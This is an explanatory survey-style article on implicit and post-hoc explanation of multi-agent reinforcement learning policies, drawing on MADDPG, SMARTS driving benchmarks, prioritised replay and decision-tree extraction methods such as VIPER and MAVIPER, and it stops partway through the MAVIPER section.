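# Implicit and post-hoc explanation of multi-agent reinforcement learning policies

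## What is a multi-agent policy, and what counts as explaining it?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, called agents, learn to act in a shared environment through trial, error and reward. An agent may be a car in simulated traffic, a warehouse robot or one unit in a video game. In most current systems, a neural network called the policy network turns what an agent observes into its next action. The network consists of many numerical weights, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why the agent acted as it did.

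When a self-driving car brakes, a passenger wants to understand why, and an engineer wants to find the fault behind it. After a crash, an investigator or regulator has to judge whether the policy was to blame. The literature calls these people stakeholders, and researchers have two broad ways of explaining a policy to them. Implicit explanation builds transparency into the policy or its training, for example by having the agent learn a short set of rules instead of a network. Post-hoc explanation describes or visualizes a policy after training, without changing it. Researchers disagree about which is better, and both become harder when several agents learn together.

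### Learning from reward

With a single agent, reinforcement learning runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and collects a reward $r_t$, a number that the designers' reward function computes. A driving agent might gain a little for each metre of progress and lose a lot for a collision. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones scaled down:

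$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward ten steps away counts about 60 per cent as much as the same reward received immediately.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that leads from observations to actions, or to probabilities over actions. To improve it, many methods estimate Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy from then on. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule of Q-learning, one of the oldest such methods:

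$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that the action led to, and $\alpha$ sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose the agent values braking at 4, brakes, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a situation whose best action it values at 6. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this experience implies a value of $1 + 0.95 \times 6 = 6.7$ for braking. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 4 to 4.27. Training consists of many thousands of such corrections.

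Other methods adjust the policy network's weights directly to increase the expected return. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches. They train the policy network, called the actor, using Q-values estimated by a second network, called the critic.

Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, points out that a reinforcement learning agent has to weigh short-term and long-term consequences, whereas a system that labels pictures gets immediate feedback on each label. Explanation methods designed for picture labelling can show which part of the input mattered to an action, but they miss the reason for the action when it is an event the agent expects twenty steps later. A Q-value accounts for later consequences, but it combines everything the agent expects into one number.

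### Several agents, one environment

Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets out the standard cooperative version of the problem. There are $n$ agents, and agent $i$ has its own policy

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i),$$

the probability that it takes action $a_i$ given $h_i$, the history of its own past actions and observations. The reward is a function $R(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ of the true situation and of every agent's action. So each policy has only local information to go on, while its success depends on what everyone does. In competitive or mixed problems each agent has a reward of its own, but the others' actions still affect it.

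The history matters because a single observation can leave out information the agent needs. Amato warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory, though they do well in some simple problems. But memory makes the policy harder to survey. By Amato's count, an agent with two possible actions and three possible observations at each of four steps has $2^{81}$ deterministic policies, more than $10^{24}$.

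A central controller could choose actions for all the agents, but this requires fast and reliable communication while they act, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten cars with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations at every step. Alternatively, each agent can learn alone and treat the others as part of its environment, but that environment keeps changing. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that every agent's policy shifts during training, so an action that worked earlier may later fail, and changes in the agent's own policy do not explain why. To show how noisy the learning signal can become, they also prove that in a game where each agent picks 0 or 1 and all score only if they agree, the probability that one sample moves the policies in the right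 direction halves with each added agent.

Their remedy follows a scheme known as centralised training with decentralised execution. During training the agents learn with shared information. Afterwards each acts on its own observations alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls the scheme the dominant one for cooperative MARL and describes it as a design principle that many algorithms share. The algorithm of Lowe and colleagues, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), shows the principle plainly:

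1. Each agent $i$ acts on its own observation, $a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$, with some random noise so that it tries new things. Here $\mu_i$ is its actor.
2. The training program stores everyone's observations, actions and rewards together.
3. Each agent's critic estimates $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, where $\mathbf{x}$ contains the observations of all agents. Training pulls this estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of what all the agents would do next.
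4. The program adjusts the weights of $\mu_i$ so that its action scores higher with the critic, given what the other agents did.
5. When training ends, the developers discard the critics and keep the actors.

The critic removes much of the instability because it takes the other agents' actions as inputs. Given the current state and every agent's action, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on the policies that chose those actions.

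Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG on simulated agents in a two-dimensional world, using two-layer policy networks with 64 units per layer. In one game, a speaker knows the colour of the target landmark but cannot move, while a listener can move but does not know the target. After 25,000 rounds of training, MADDPG listeners reached the target 84.0 per cent of the time. Listeners trained with DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends, reached it 32.0 per cent of the time, and those trained with four other single-agent methods did so between 13.6 and 24.8 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that shared information helps learning in a toy world, but weak evidence that it would help in traffic. According to Amato, few people still use MADDPG itself, although the centralised critic is now widely used.

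This scheme makes explanation harder because only the critic received information about the whole scene, and the critic is not deployed with the agent. An engineer who keeps a copy can use it to estimate how good an action was given the whole scene. That estimate guided training, but it doesn't show how the actor chose the action, because the actor used less information and a different computation.

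### A car on a ramp

Most work on reinforcement learning for driving has trained one vehicle at a time. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that this produces self-centred and possibly aggressive driving, which is one reason to train cars together. Joint training also affects how we explain a car's actions, as an invented example shows. Car A is on a ramp, about to join a motorway, and car B is in the lane A needs. The two have trained together, and B has learned to slow down and open a gap, which A accelerates into.

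Suppose a safe merge is worth 10 to A, a near-collision is worth −30, and waiting at the end of the ramp is worth 2. If B opens the gap with probability $p$, accelerating is worth $10p - 30(1-p)$, or $40p - 30$, which is better than waiting when $p$ exceeds 0.8. If B learned to open the gap 95 per cent of the time, accelerating is worth 8, so A accelerates. If B had learned to open it only 70 per cent of the time, accelerating from the same place would be worth −2 and A would have learned to wait, even though A's observation just before the decision could be identical in both cases.

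Part of the reason for A's action therefore lies in B's policy. A's network has no input for $p$, but training fitted A's weights to B's usual behavior. A tool that inspects A alone may highlight B's position and speed without revealing the assumption about B's next move built into A's policy. This omission matters when a human driver who does not yield replaces B. Similarly, under the single-agent methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. This looks like poor navigation if one overlooks the speaker, which under DDPG sent the same message every time.

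A also sees only part of the scene. For example, a lorry behind B might be hidden from A's sensors but leave B plenty of room to slow down. When A decides to accelerate, the lorry can influence it only through B's visible movement, although an investigator with a recording of the whole road might mention the lorry when explaining the decision. During training, a centralised critic may also have received the lorry's observations, so the lorry may have affected A's weights. Whether the lorry belongs in the explanation depends on whether the investigator is asking about the decision or about the training that produced the policy.

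A shared reward makes it hard to tell what each agent contributed. Suppose the designers give every car the same score, the average speed of traffic minus a penalty for collisions. When the merge goes smoothly, the score rises, but it does not show how much of the rise came from A's acceleration and how much from B's braking. B did worse if judged on its own speed. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) describes this as the multi-agent credit assignment problem, in which each agent has to deduce its own contribution from the team's reward. The problem can mislead both the agents and the people studying them. Lowe and colleagues note that a speaker who names the right colour still loses reward if the listener walks the wrong way.

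### What the words mean

Most papers call implicit explanation "intrinsic interpretability", and some authors would not call it explanation at all. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cites Zachary Lipton's view that explanation is post-hoc interpretability. Vouros prefers to separate the interpretation, which is the content a readable model provides, from the explanation, which is the form in which a user receives that content. In the ramp case, the content might be "B's speed fell by 3 metres per second". An engineer could read it as a number on a chart, while a passenger would want a spoken sentence.

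Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why A accelerated at a particular moment. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole, such as how A generally behaves on ramps. With several agents, "the whole" can mean either A's policy or the joint behaviour of all the cars. *From Individual Decisions to Team Emergence*, a survey of cooperative MARL, deals with this by using four levels: the individual agent, the interaction between agents, the strategy of the team and the performance of the system.

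Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the decision. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) use the related term fidelity and warn about methods that learn to justify an agent's actions from examples of human justifications. These methods can produce explanations that are "plausible but not valid", and any trust they create has no basis in how the agent decides.

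Agreement between an explanation and the agent's actions is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks. Suppose a simple rule, "accelerate when the lane is clear", predicts A's action in 98 of 100 recorded merges. A's network may instead be responding to B slowing down, which in those recordings nearly always came just before the lane cleared. The rule would then give the wrong reason for A's actions despite predicting them well. Only an unusual merge would reveal the error, such as one where the lane clears because B has changed lanes at full speed.

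### Two ways of drawing the line

Nearly all surveys of explainable reinforcement learning use the labels intrinsic and post-hoc, but their definitions vary. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two by timing. A model is intrinsic if its makers restrict its complexity during training so that people can understand it, and an explanation is post-hoc if it comes from analysing the model afterwards. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives, uses the same division. Saulières defines intrinsic explanation by the policy itself, which must be interpretable by design, for instance as a set of rules. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports another definition, in which intrinsic explanations come from the structure of the model and post-hoc ones from processing data.

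The choice of definition makes no difference for most methods. A heat map of what a finished network responded to is post-hoc under any definition, and a rule set that the agent learned directly is intrinsic. The definitions conflict when someone trains a network first and then trains a readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate it. The tree is post-hoc if the definition depends on timing, because it was made after the network was trained. But if the developers then use the tree to drive the car, the explanation is intrinsic under a definition that depends on whether the model choosing the actions is readable.

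The surveys disagree about how to classify PIRL, a method that searches for a short, human-readable program that behaves as much as possible like a trained network. Puiutta and Veith list it as intrinsic, even though they sort methods by timing and list as post-hoc a decision-tree method that also explains a trained network. Milani and colleagues describe PIRL as post-hoc conversion into an interpretable policy. The problem extends beyond PIRL. Saulières puts 88 works under interpretable policies, and 34 of them learn a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates an opaque one.

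*Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses this problem by classifying methods by purpose. Imitating a network is intrinsic if the goal is to obtain a readable policy, and post-hoc if the goal is to explain the network. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the two categories overlap, describing intrinsically interpretable models as obtained "by design or post hoc extraction". They introduce a separate term, direct interpretability, for methods that explain the trained network without extracting a second model from it.

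The same decision tree can steer a car itself or serve as a surrogate for the neural network that does. For anyone deciding whether to trust the car, the most useful question is probably which model is steering. If the tree steers, its branches are the decision procedure, and it remains to be shown whether it drives as well as the network did. If the network steers, someone has to measure how faithfully the tree reproduces the network's decisions.

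Even a decision tree that controls a car directly doesn't show how its rules depend on other agents' behaviour. A branch in A's tree might be "accelerate if the gap exceeds 12 metres". This rule is easy to read, but it leaves out the fact that the 12-metre threshold suits a road on which cars like B keep widening the gap.

### How little of this work is multi-agent

Reviews of the field cannot show precisely what share of it is multi-agent, partly because some of the larger ones exclude multi-agent work. Bekkemoen's review of 189 studies excludes work that focuses on multi-agent learning. Milani and colleagues considered only single-agent techniques when they chose 49 representative papers. Saulières covers more than 250 papers, including some multi-agent methods, but does not organise them by number of agents. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022)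 is unusual in recording whether each method handles one agent or several.

Researchers who work on explaining multi-agent policies say the topic has received little study. Poupart and colleagues call interpretability in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning "anecdotal" and cite six papers. In *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess finds that most explanation research concerns single agents.

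Existing explanation methods leave two gaps. Boggess, Kraus and Feng observe in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* that most multi-agent methods explain centralised systems and do not deal with the uncertainty that arises when agents act separately. Subagdja and Tan, who developed MEASE, a method for describing joint behaviour, find that most existing tools explain individual agents' decisions and overlook how the agents coordinate over time. The ramp case falls into both gaps because A and B each act on their own observations and carry out the merge together.

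## Do training priorities or drawn waypoints explain what a car does?

In a course project at the University of Southern California, *On Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients and their Explainability for SMARTS Environment*, Mittal and Malte (2023) trained simulated cars together and claimed to offer both implicit and post-hoc explanations of the result. They called the replay buffer the implicit explanation. This is a store of past driving from which the training program picks examples to learn from, and theirs favoured crashes and other trouble. The post-hoc explanation was a row of blue waypoints on the road, visible in screenshots of the simulation. They wrote that these explanations could appeal to various stakeholders, but they did not test this with anyone.

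The project is small and dates from an early stage of this research. Its two ideas are still tempting because a list of training priorities and a drawn path both seem to make a car's behavior transparent.

### The simulator and its scoring

The cars drove in SMARTS (Scalable Multi-Agent RL Training School), a simulator built by Huawei researchers and university colleagues. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020) argue in *SMARTS* that self-driving cars of the time avoided interaction, slowing down and waiting where a person would have found a way through. SMARTS therefore fills the road with other vehicles that can react to the cars in training, some following scripts and others using learned policies.

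Zhou and colleagues also propose a scale of multi-agent learning, from M0 (fixed rules) to M5 (cars that weigh their effect on traffic as a whole). MADDPG, the algorithm with centralised critics, fits level M3, where cars learn together and then act separately. The paper's example of what a car learns at this level is "some of them will give me the gap", which is what car A assumed about car B on the ramp.

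A 2022 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, used SMARTS as its platform. One task closely resembled the ramp case. According to the SMARTS documentation, one car merges onto a three-lane highway while a second car, driven by the same entrant's policy, yields to traffic from the ramp. *Driving SMARTS Competition at NeurIPS 2022* (Rasouli, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers prepared 128 scenarios. In 57 of them, the surrounding traffic replayed recordings of real driving and could not react, so a policy could not rely on that traffic to make room.

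The organisers scored each entry on four metrics, all of which are better when smaller:

- Completion is the number of failed scenarios divided by the number of scenarios.
- Time is the average number of steps a scenario takes.
- Humanness combines a term for distance to obstacles, jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) and distance from the centre of the lane.
- Rules covers speeding and driving in the wrong direction.

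Completion decided the ranking, and the other three metrics only broke ties. None of the four metrics assesses whether anyone can understand the car. *Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a later benchmark on the platform, doesn't assess this either. It averages scores for safety, efficiency, human-likeness and completion.

### Tenth place or better than the winners?

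Mittal and Malte trained MADDPG with a prioritised replay buffer and MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), an actor-critic method that alternates between gathering experience and making several rounds of updates from it. They never entered the competition, but they computed the scores with the organisers' evaluation code and estimated where each algorithm would have ranked. In the table, ranks are in brackets, with an asterisk if estimated.

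| Entry | Completion | Time | Humanness | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place (tjudrllab-fanta) | 0.24 (1) | 385.43 (1) | 8161.24 (16) | 1.03 (12) |
| Second place (VCR) | 0.31 (2) | 467.30 (4) | 4292.02 (12) | 16.96 (17) |
| Third place (AID) | 0.32 (3) | 386.43 (2) | 641.86 (4) | 0.43 (10) |
| MAPPO | 0.72 (16*) | 723.1 (13*) | 4865.07 (13*) | 0.72 (12*) |
| MADDPG | 0.64 (10*) | 746.29 (15*) | 1362.7 (9*) | 0.22 (9*) |

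In their section on explainability, Mittal and Malte say that MADDPG outperformed the top three entries. This is true for rules, where its score of 0.22 beats all three. On humanness, it beat the first two teams but lost to the third. On completion, the metric that mattered most, its failure rate was twice that of the third-placed team. It also took nearly twice as long as the winner. Slow driving may partly explain the good rules score, since a slow car seldom breaks the speed limit. Mittal and Malte acknowledge in their conclusion that the model falls short of the best approaches, and the table supports this.

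There is some doubt about the scores themselves, because Mittal and Malte describe completion as the number of crashes per episode, which is not quite the organisers' definition. They also stopped training before the policy had settled, because their time on the university's computing cluster was running out. They suggest two further reasons for the gap: the leading teams used bird's-eye images of the road, and their own training settings may have been poor. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well MADDPG with a prioritised buffer could drive.

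They credit the buffer for MADDPG's lead over MAPPO but report no run of MADDPG without it, so the algorithm alone might account for the difference. Zhou and colleagues had already compared cars trained by MADDPG with cars that each learned separately by PPO, the method MAPPO extends. At an intersection with background traffic, the MADDPG cars completed 70 per cent of their missions and the PPO cars 45 per cent. PPO did better in a scenario where cars from two sides had to weave through each other, with 98 per cent against MADDPG's 80.

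Even if the buffer did improve the scores, that would only show that the car drives better, which doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand.

### What the buffer rehearses

A replay buffer holds records called transitions. Each contains a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. The training program draws transitions from the buffer repeatedly, so the same one can contribute to several updates of the network. Early systems drew transitions uniformly at random.

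Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed drawing the more surprising ones more often. They measured surprise by the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent expected and the value the experience implied. In the earlier Q-learning example the agent valued braking at 4 and the experience implied 6.7, so the error was 2.7. If transition $i$ has priority $p_i$, the probability of drawing it is

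$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\,a}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,a}}$$

The exponent $a$ sets how strongly the priorities count. At $a = 0$ every transition is equally likely.

Suppose a buffer holds three transitions: a crash with priority 8, a broken traffic rule with priority 3 and a stretch of ordinary driving with priority 1. With $a = 1$, the priorities sum to 12, so the probabilities are $8/12 = 0.67$, $3/12 = 0.25$ and $1/12 = 0.08$. The training program replays the crash eight times as often as the ordinary driving. With $a = 0.6$, the value Schaul and colleagues chose for this version of the method, the probabilities become 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16.

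Training priorities are meant to speed up learning. Schaul and colleagues illustrate the need with a toy task in which an agent must choose correctly $n$ times in a row to earn any reward. Random choices succeed with probability $2^{-n}$, so successes are rare among many similar failures. Adding priorities to a standard learning algorithm improved its results in 41 of 49 Atari games. Crashes are similarly rare in most driving data, so it makes sense to replay them more often. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the technique to language models, again to choose what to learn from.

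Mittal and Malte changed the criteria for prioritizing transitions. They say in one passage that they ranked transitions by accidents, rule violations, completion time and jerk, and in another that the priorities came from gradients of speed, acceleration and completion rate. They give no formula or weights, so a reader could not reconstruct the buffer to use it as an explanation.

Exact priorities would still be a poor guide to what shaped the network. How often crashes come up depends on what else is in the buffer. If it holds one crash at priority 8 and 992 ordinary transitions at priority 1, the crash accounts for only 0.8 per cent of draws. There is also a correction to consider. Rehearsing some events too often distorts the agent's estimates, so Schaul and colleagues shrink the updates from frequently drawn transitions, using the weight

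$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{b}$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions in the buffer and $b$ rises to 1 by the end of training. They then divide all the weights by the largest. In the three-transition example with $b = 1$, the crash ends up with a weight of 0.125 and the ordinary driving with a weight of 1. The program rehearses the crash eight times as often, and each rehearsal counts an eighth as much. Mittal and Malte do not say whether they used this correction.

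A high priority based on surprise may not even mark an important event. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) points out that temporal-difference errors can mix up what the agent has yet to learn with randomness that learning cannot remove. If other drivers cut in unpredictably, those moments will keep surprising the agent however often it replays them.

### Why did the car wait just now?

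Suppose car A is on its ramp again and trained with priorities of 8, 3 and 1. It accelerates into the gap in the morning but waits in the evening, when B is slightly further forward. If a passenger asks why it waited this time, the priorities cannot explain the difference, because they were the same on both occasions. "It rehearsed crashes often" fits waiting, because A might have hit B, but it fits accelerating just as well, because A might have learned that cars that hesitate on ramps get hit from behind. Even someone who knew the priorities perfectly could not predict from them whether A would accelerate or wait.

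Like the critic, the replay buffer is used only during training, so A does not use it while driving. The actor is as opaque as one trained with uniform sampling. Prioritised replay therefore meets neither Puiutta and Veith's definition of intrinsic explanation nor Saulières's.

The priorities can help answer questions about training. If a regulator wanted to know whether the developers made their cars practise dangerous situations, a documented priority formula and the contents of the buffer would be useful evidence.

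The developers can explain A's waiting by its training priorities only if they show that the heavy rehearsal of crashes affected that decision. They could retrain A with crashes at ordinary priority and place both versions in the evening's situation. If the original waits and the retrained car accelerates, across enough training runs to rule out chance, then the heavy rehearsal is part of the reason A waits. If B is also learning, they would have to hold its policy fixed while retraining A. Otherwise B might learn to yield more or less, and A's new behaviour could be a response to that. The experiment would still not show what in the evening's traffic led A to wait.

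### Blue dots on the road

Mittal and Malte say that the blue waypoints depict post-hoc explainability, but they don't say what computed them. Their claim rests on two screenshots, one of a highway merge and one of an intersection. SMARTS has a browser tool called Envision that, according to the SMARTS *Visualization* page, shows the environment's state in real time.

At best, the waypoints mark the path the policy has selected and so show where the car is heading. A passenger who sees the line bend into the left lane can expect a lane change and brace for it, and experiments with passengers can measure this benefit. But the line doesn't show why the car is changing lanes. It would look the same if the car were overtaking a lorry, making room for a vehicle on a ramp or preparing to turn left.

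A less generous reading, which may well be right, is that the blue dots are the waypoints SMARTS supplies to the car as an input. SMARTS's *Observation, Action, and Reward* page lists waypoints among the observations an agent can receive, and the SMARTS reference pages describe them as evenly spaced points "showing potential routes ahead". Rasouli and colleagues note that not all waypoints lead to the goal, and that the second-placed team had to write a procedure for picking the right set. If the dots are these waypoints, they were on the road before the policy decided anything, and the same dots would appear if an untrained network controlled the car from the same position.

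Because the points are evenly spaced, they also don't show the car's speed. On the ramp, they would lead into B's lane whether A was about to accelerate or wait, and the passenger wants that choice explained.

To explain what the car does, the display would have to show a path that comes from the policy and indicate when the car is predicted to reach each point. It would also have to show the rejected alternative and why it was rejected. In the ramp case, it might show that the estimated value is 8 for A accelerating and 2 for A waiting, and that the 8 depends on B opening a gap 95 per cent of the time. Someone would then have to check that the stated reason is the real one, for example by making B hold its speed in the simulator and seeing whether A waits instead, as the explanation implies.

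The competition's winning entries came closer to having such reasons available, although Rasouli and colleagues present them simply as ways to drive:

- The first-placed system had a separate rule for speed. It multiplied a baseline, set by the curve of the lane, by a factor for how dense the nearby traffic was. "I slowed down because traffic got heavier" could be a literal report of that calculation.
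- The second-placed system ran each proposed move through a network that labelled it as safe or as one of five kinds of trouble, such as a collision or leaving the road. The label on a rejected move is at least the start of a reason.
- The third-placed system predicted where nearby vehicles would go, generated several candidate paths and scored each for collisions, comfort and progress. If every candidate led to a collision, it braked. A screen could draw the rejected path and the predicted crash.

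Neural networks produced the labels in the second system and the predictions in the third, so an engineer could still ask why the network predicted a crash. But both systems used these outputs to choose the action, whereas the buffer was never used that way and the blue dots may not have been.

### A later proposal for driving

*A Hybrid Decision-Making Framework for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Environments*, a more recent paper in the journal *Vehicles*, proposes combining MARL with explanation tools from the start. Its agents divide the work of driving. One might avoid obstacles, another plan the trajectory and a third predict what other road users intend. This use of "multi-agent" differs from cars that learn to drive among one another. It could make some explanations easier, because if the car brakes, an engineer can ask which agent triggered it. The engineer would still need to know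 why that agent did so and how the system resolves conflicts between agents.

According to the abstract, the explanation tools are meant to give interpretable reasons for decisions, so that people can understand them and regulators can check compliance. This is a better target than Mittal and Malte's because the reasons apply to particular decisions. However, the abstract does not name the tools, and it describes only a planned test. The system "will be validated" in CARLA, another driving simulator, to demonstrate better driving in dangerous and ambiguous situations. The abstract mentions no test of the explanations with people.

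*Interpreting multi-agent reinforcement learning decisions via key feature activation* (2026) modifies the networks of several MARL algorithms to make them interpretable and compares them with the originals in simulated environments, where the modified ones made better decisions. The paper also evaluates the explanations for sparsity and faithfulness, which Mittal and Malte did not try to measure.

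## Can a trained network be replaced by decision trees?

Developers can replace a trained network with a readable model that chooses the actions, whereas waypoints and replay buffers leave the opaque network in control of the car. The replacement is usually a decision tree fitted to imitate the trained network. Two methods, MAVIPER (2022) and its successor HYDRAVIPER (2025), do this for teams of agents by extending VIPER (2018), an algorithm for a single agent.

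### Reading and checking a tree

A decision-tree policy picks an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one feature of the observation with a threshold, the result determines the next test, and the path ends at a leaf that holds an action. On the ramp, car A's tree might first test whether the gap in the lane exceeds 12 metres. If it doesn't, A waits. If it does, the tree then tests whether B's speed is falling, and A accelerates only if it is. To find out why A waited, an engineer follows one path with at most two conditions.

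The depth of a tree is the largest number of tests on any path. A tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d - 1$ tests and $2^d$ leaves, so it has at most 15 tests at depth 4 and 63 at depth 6. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) limit trees to a depth of 6. They regard small trees as interpretable because a person can take in the whole tree at once, make sense of each part separately, and verify the tree.

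Software can verify a decision tree because the tree divides all possible observations into regions and assigns one action to each. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, the paper that introduced VIPER, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) checked a tree for a toy version of the video game Pong in which a paddle must stop a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree had 31 nodes (tests and leaves together) and played perfectly in trials, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers located the region where the tree chose a poor action and added one node at the top to override it. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses.

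That proof needs exact equations for how the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues could not attempt it for the real Atari Pong because they had no such equations. An engineer checking a car likewise has no exact equations for how other drivers move.

### Copying a network where mistakes are costly

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains trees directly from reward, and *Cognition to Control* (2026) does the same for three carriers moving a load together. A network is usually easier to train well, so VIPER starts with a trained network and trains a tree to copy it.

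A simple way to copy a network is to record what it does in each situation and fit a decision tree to the recording. But the tree will sometimes make mistakes, and a mistake can lead to situations that the network never encountered and the recording therefore doesn't cover. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025), the HYDRAVIPER paper, tested this method on traffic lights in a simulation of Cologne. The queue length was 137.7, compared with 18.9 under the original network.

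VIPER avoids much of this problem by repeating four steps:

1. It runs the current tree and records the situations that arise. In the first round it runs the network instead.
2. The network labels each recorded situation with the action it would have taken there.
3. VIPER adds these examples to those from earlier rounds and draws a training set from the whole collection. It draws situation $s$ with a probability proportional to the weight

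$$l(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

4. It fits a new tree to the training set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in testing. In the formula, $V(s)$ is the expected return if the network keeps choosing the actions, and $\min_a Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after the worst available action. If the network outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms as Q-values.

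Suppose the value $V$ is 10 at two recorded moments. In the first, A is next to a lorry, and the worst action, steering into it, has a Q-value of −50. In the second, the road is empty, and the worst action, a needless lane change, has a Q-value of 9. The weights are $10 - (-50) = 60$ and $10 - 9 = 1$. VIPER draws the moment beside the lorry 60 times as often, so the new tree is more likely to use its limited number of tests to get that moment right. VIPER therefore ranks experiences by how much a wrong action could reduce the expected return, rather than by surprise, as Schaul and colleagues did.

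Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why counting errors is not enough to judge a copy of a network. An agent in a corridor can reach the largest prize by stepping down from a cell near the left end, or a slightly smaller one at the right end. The network goes left and steps down at the correct cell. A copy that always goes left disagrees with the network only in that cell but wins nothing, while a copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and wins nearly as much as the network.

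The weight is also limited because it depends only on the best and worst actions. A situation with one disastrous option that no reasonably accurate tree would choose gets the same weight as one where a small mistake is disastrous.

On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAGGER, an older method without VIPER's weights, needed 7,967. With 127 nodes, VIPER's tree still scored 20 out of 21. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees could be smaller and perform equally well. A person can hardly understand a tree with 769 nodes, but Bastani and colleagues were aiming for trees that software could check. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, their tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

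### Separate copies of a team

Milani and colleagues first extended VIPER to teams by applying it to one agent at a time, a method they call IVIPER. While IVIPER trains A's tree, every other agent goes on using its network. The weight for agent $i$ is

$$l_i(x) = V_i(x) - \min_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_i, a_{-i})$$

where $x$ contains the observations of all agents and $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions that the other agents' networks choose. The Q-values can come from the centralised critics, which makes this one of the few uses for a critic after training.

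This works well if only A switches to a tree. If all the agents switch, each tree faces partners it has never trained with. On the ramp, IVIPER would fit A's tree alongside B's network, which opened the gap 95 per cent of the time. B's tree is a cruder copy of that network and might open the gap only 70 per cent of the time, but A's tree would still accelerate, even though that is too seldom to make accelerating worthwhile. Even if each tree looked like a good copy when tested with the other car's network, the two trees would still have near-collisions when used together.

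Milani and colleagues note that the problem is worst for shallow trees. A shallow tree has to leave out part of what its network did, and IVIPER cannot ensure that A's and B's trees leave out matching parts. Shallow trees are the easiest for people to read, but they are also the most likely to lose the team's coordination.

### Growing the trees together

MAVIPER trains the trees of a team jointly. All the trees from the previous round act together in the simulation, so they produce the situations that a team of trees will actually meet. The networks then label these situations. MAVIPER also changes the weight:

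$$l_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\Big[\,Q_i(x, \pi_i^*(x), a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_i, a_{-i})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_i^*(x)$ is the action that agent $i$'s network would take. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the other agents' possible actions, and IVIPER assumes that these agents act exactly as their networks would.

MAVIPER then adds one level of tests to A's tree, one level to B's, and so on until all the trees reach the maximum depth. Before adding each test, it estimates what every completed tree would do in each recorded situation by fitting a temporary tree to the data at the relevant node. If too few agents would match their networks' actions in a situation, MAVIPER removes that situation from the data and uses the remaining data to choose the next test.

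In the ramp case, suppose B's tree fails to yield when a motorcycle is between the cars. A's network accelerates in these cases because its policy relies on B yielding. MAVIPER would drop these examples so that A's tree does not use a test to learn its part of a merge that will fail. But A's tree then has no examples of what to do instead in these cases, so it will follow the most similar remaining examples and might still accelerate.

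Milani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in the two-dimensional world that Lowe and colleagues built for MADDPG, and used MADDPG networks as the experts to copy. In physical deception, two defenders must cover two targets while an adversary tries to reach the real target without knowing which one it is. In cooperative navigation, three agents must spread out over three targets without colliding. In predator-prey, two slower agents chase two faster ones. The researchers trained each kind of tree ten times and evaluated it over 100 episodes of 25 steps.

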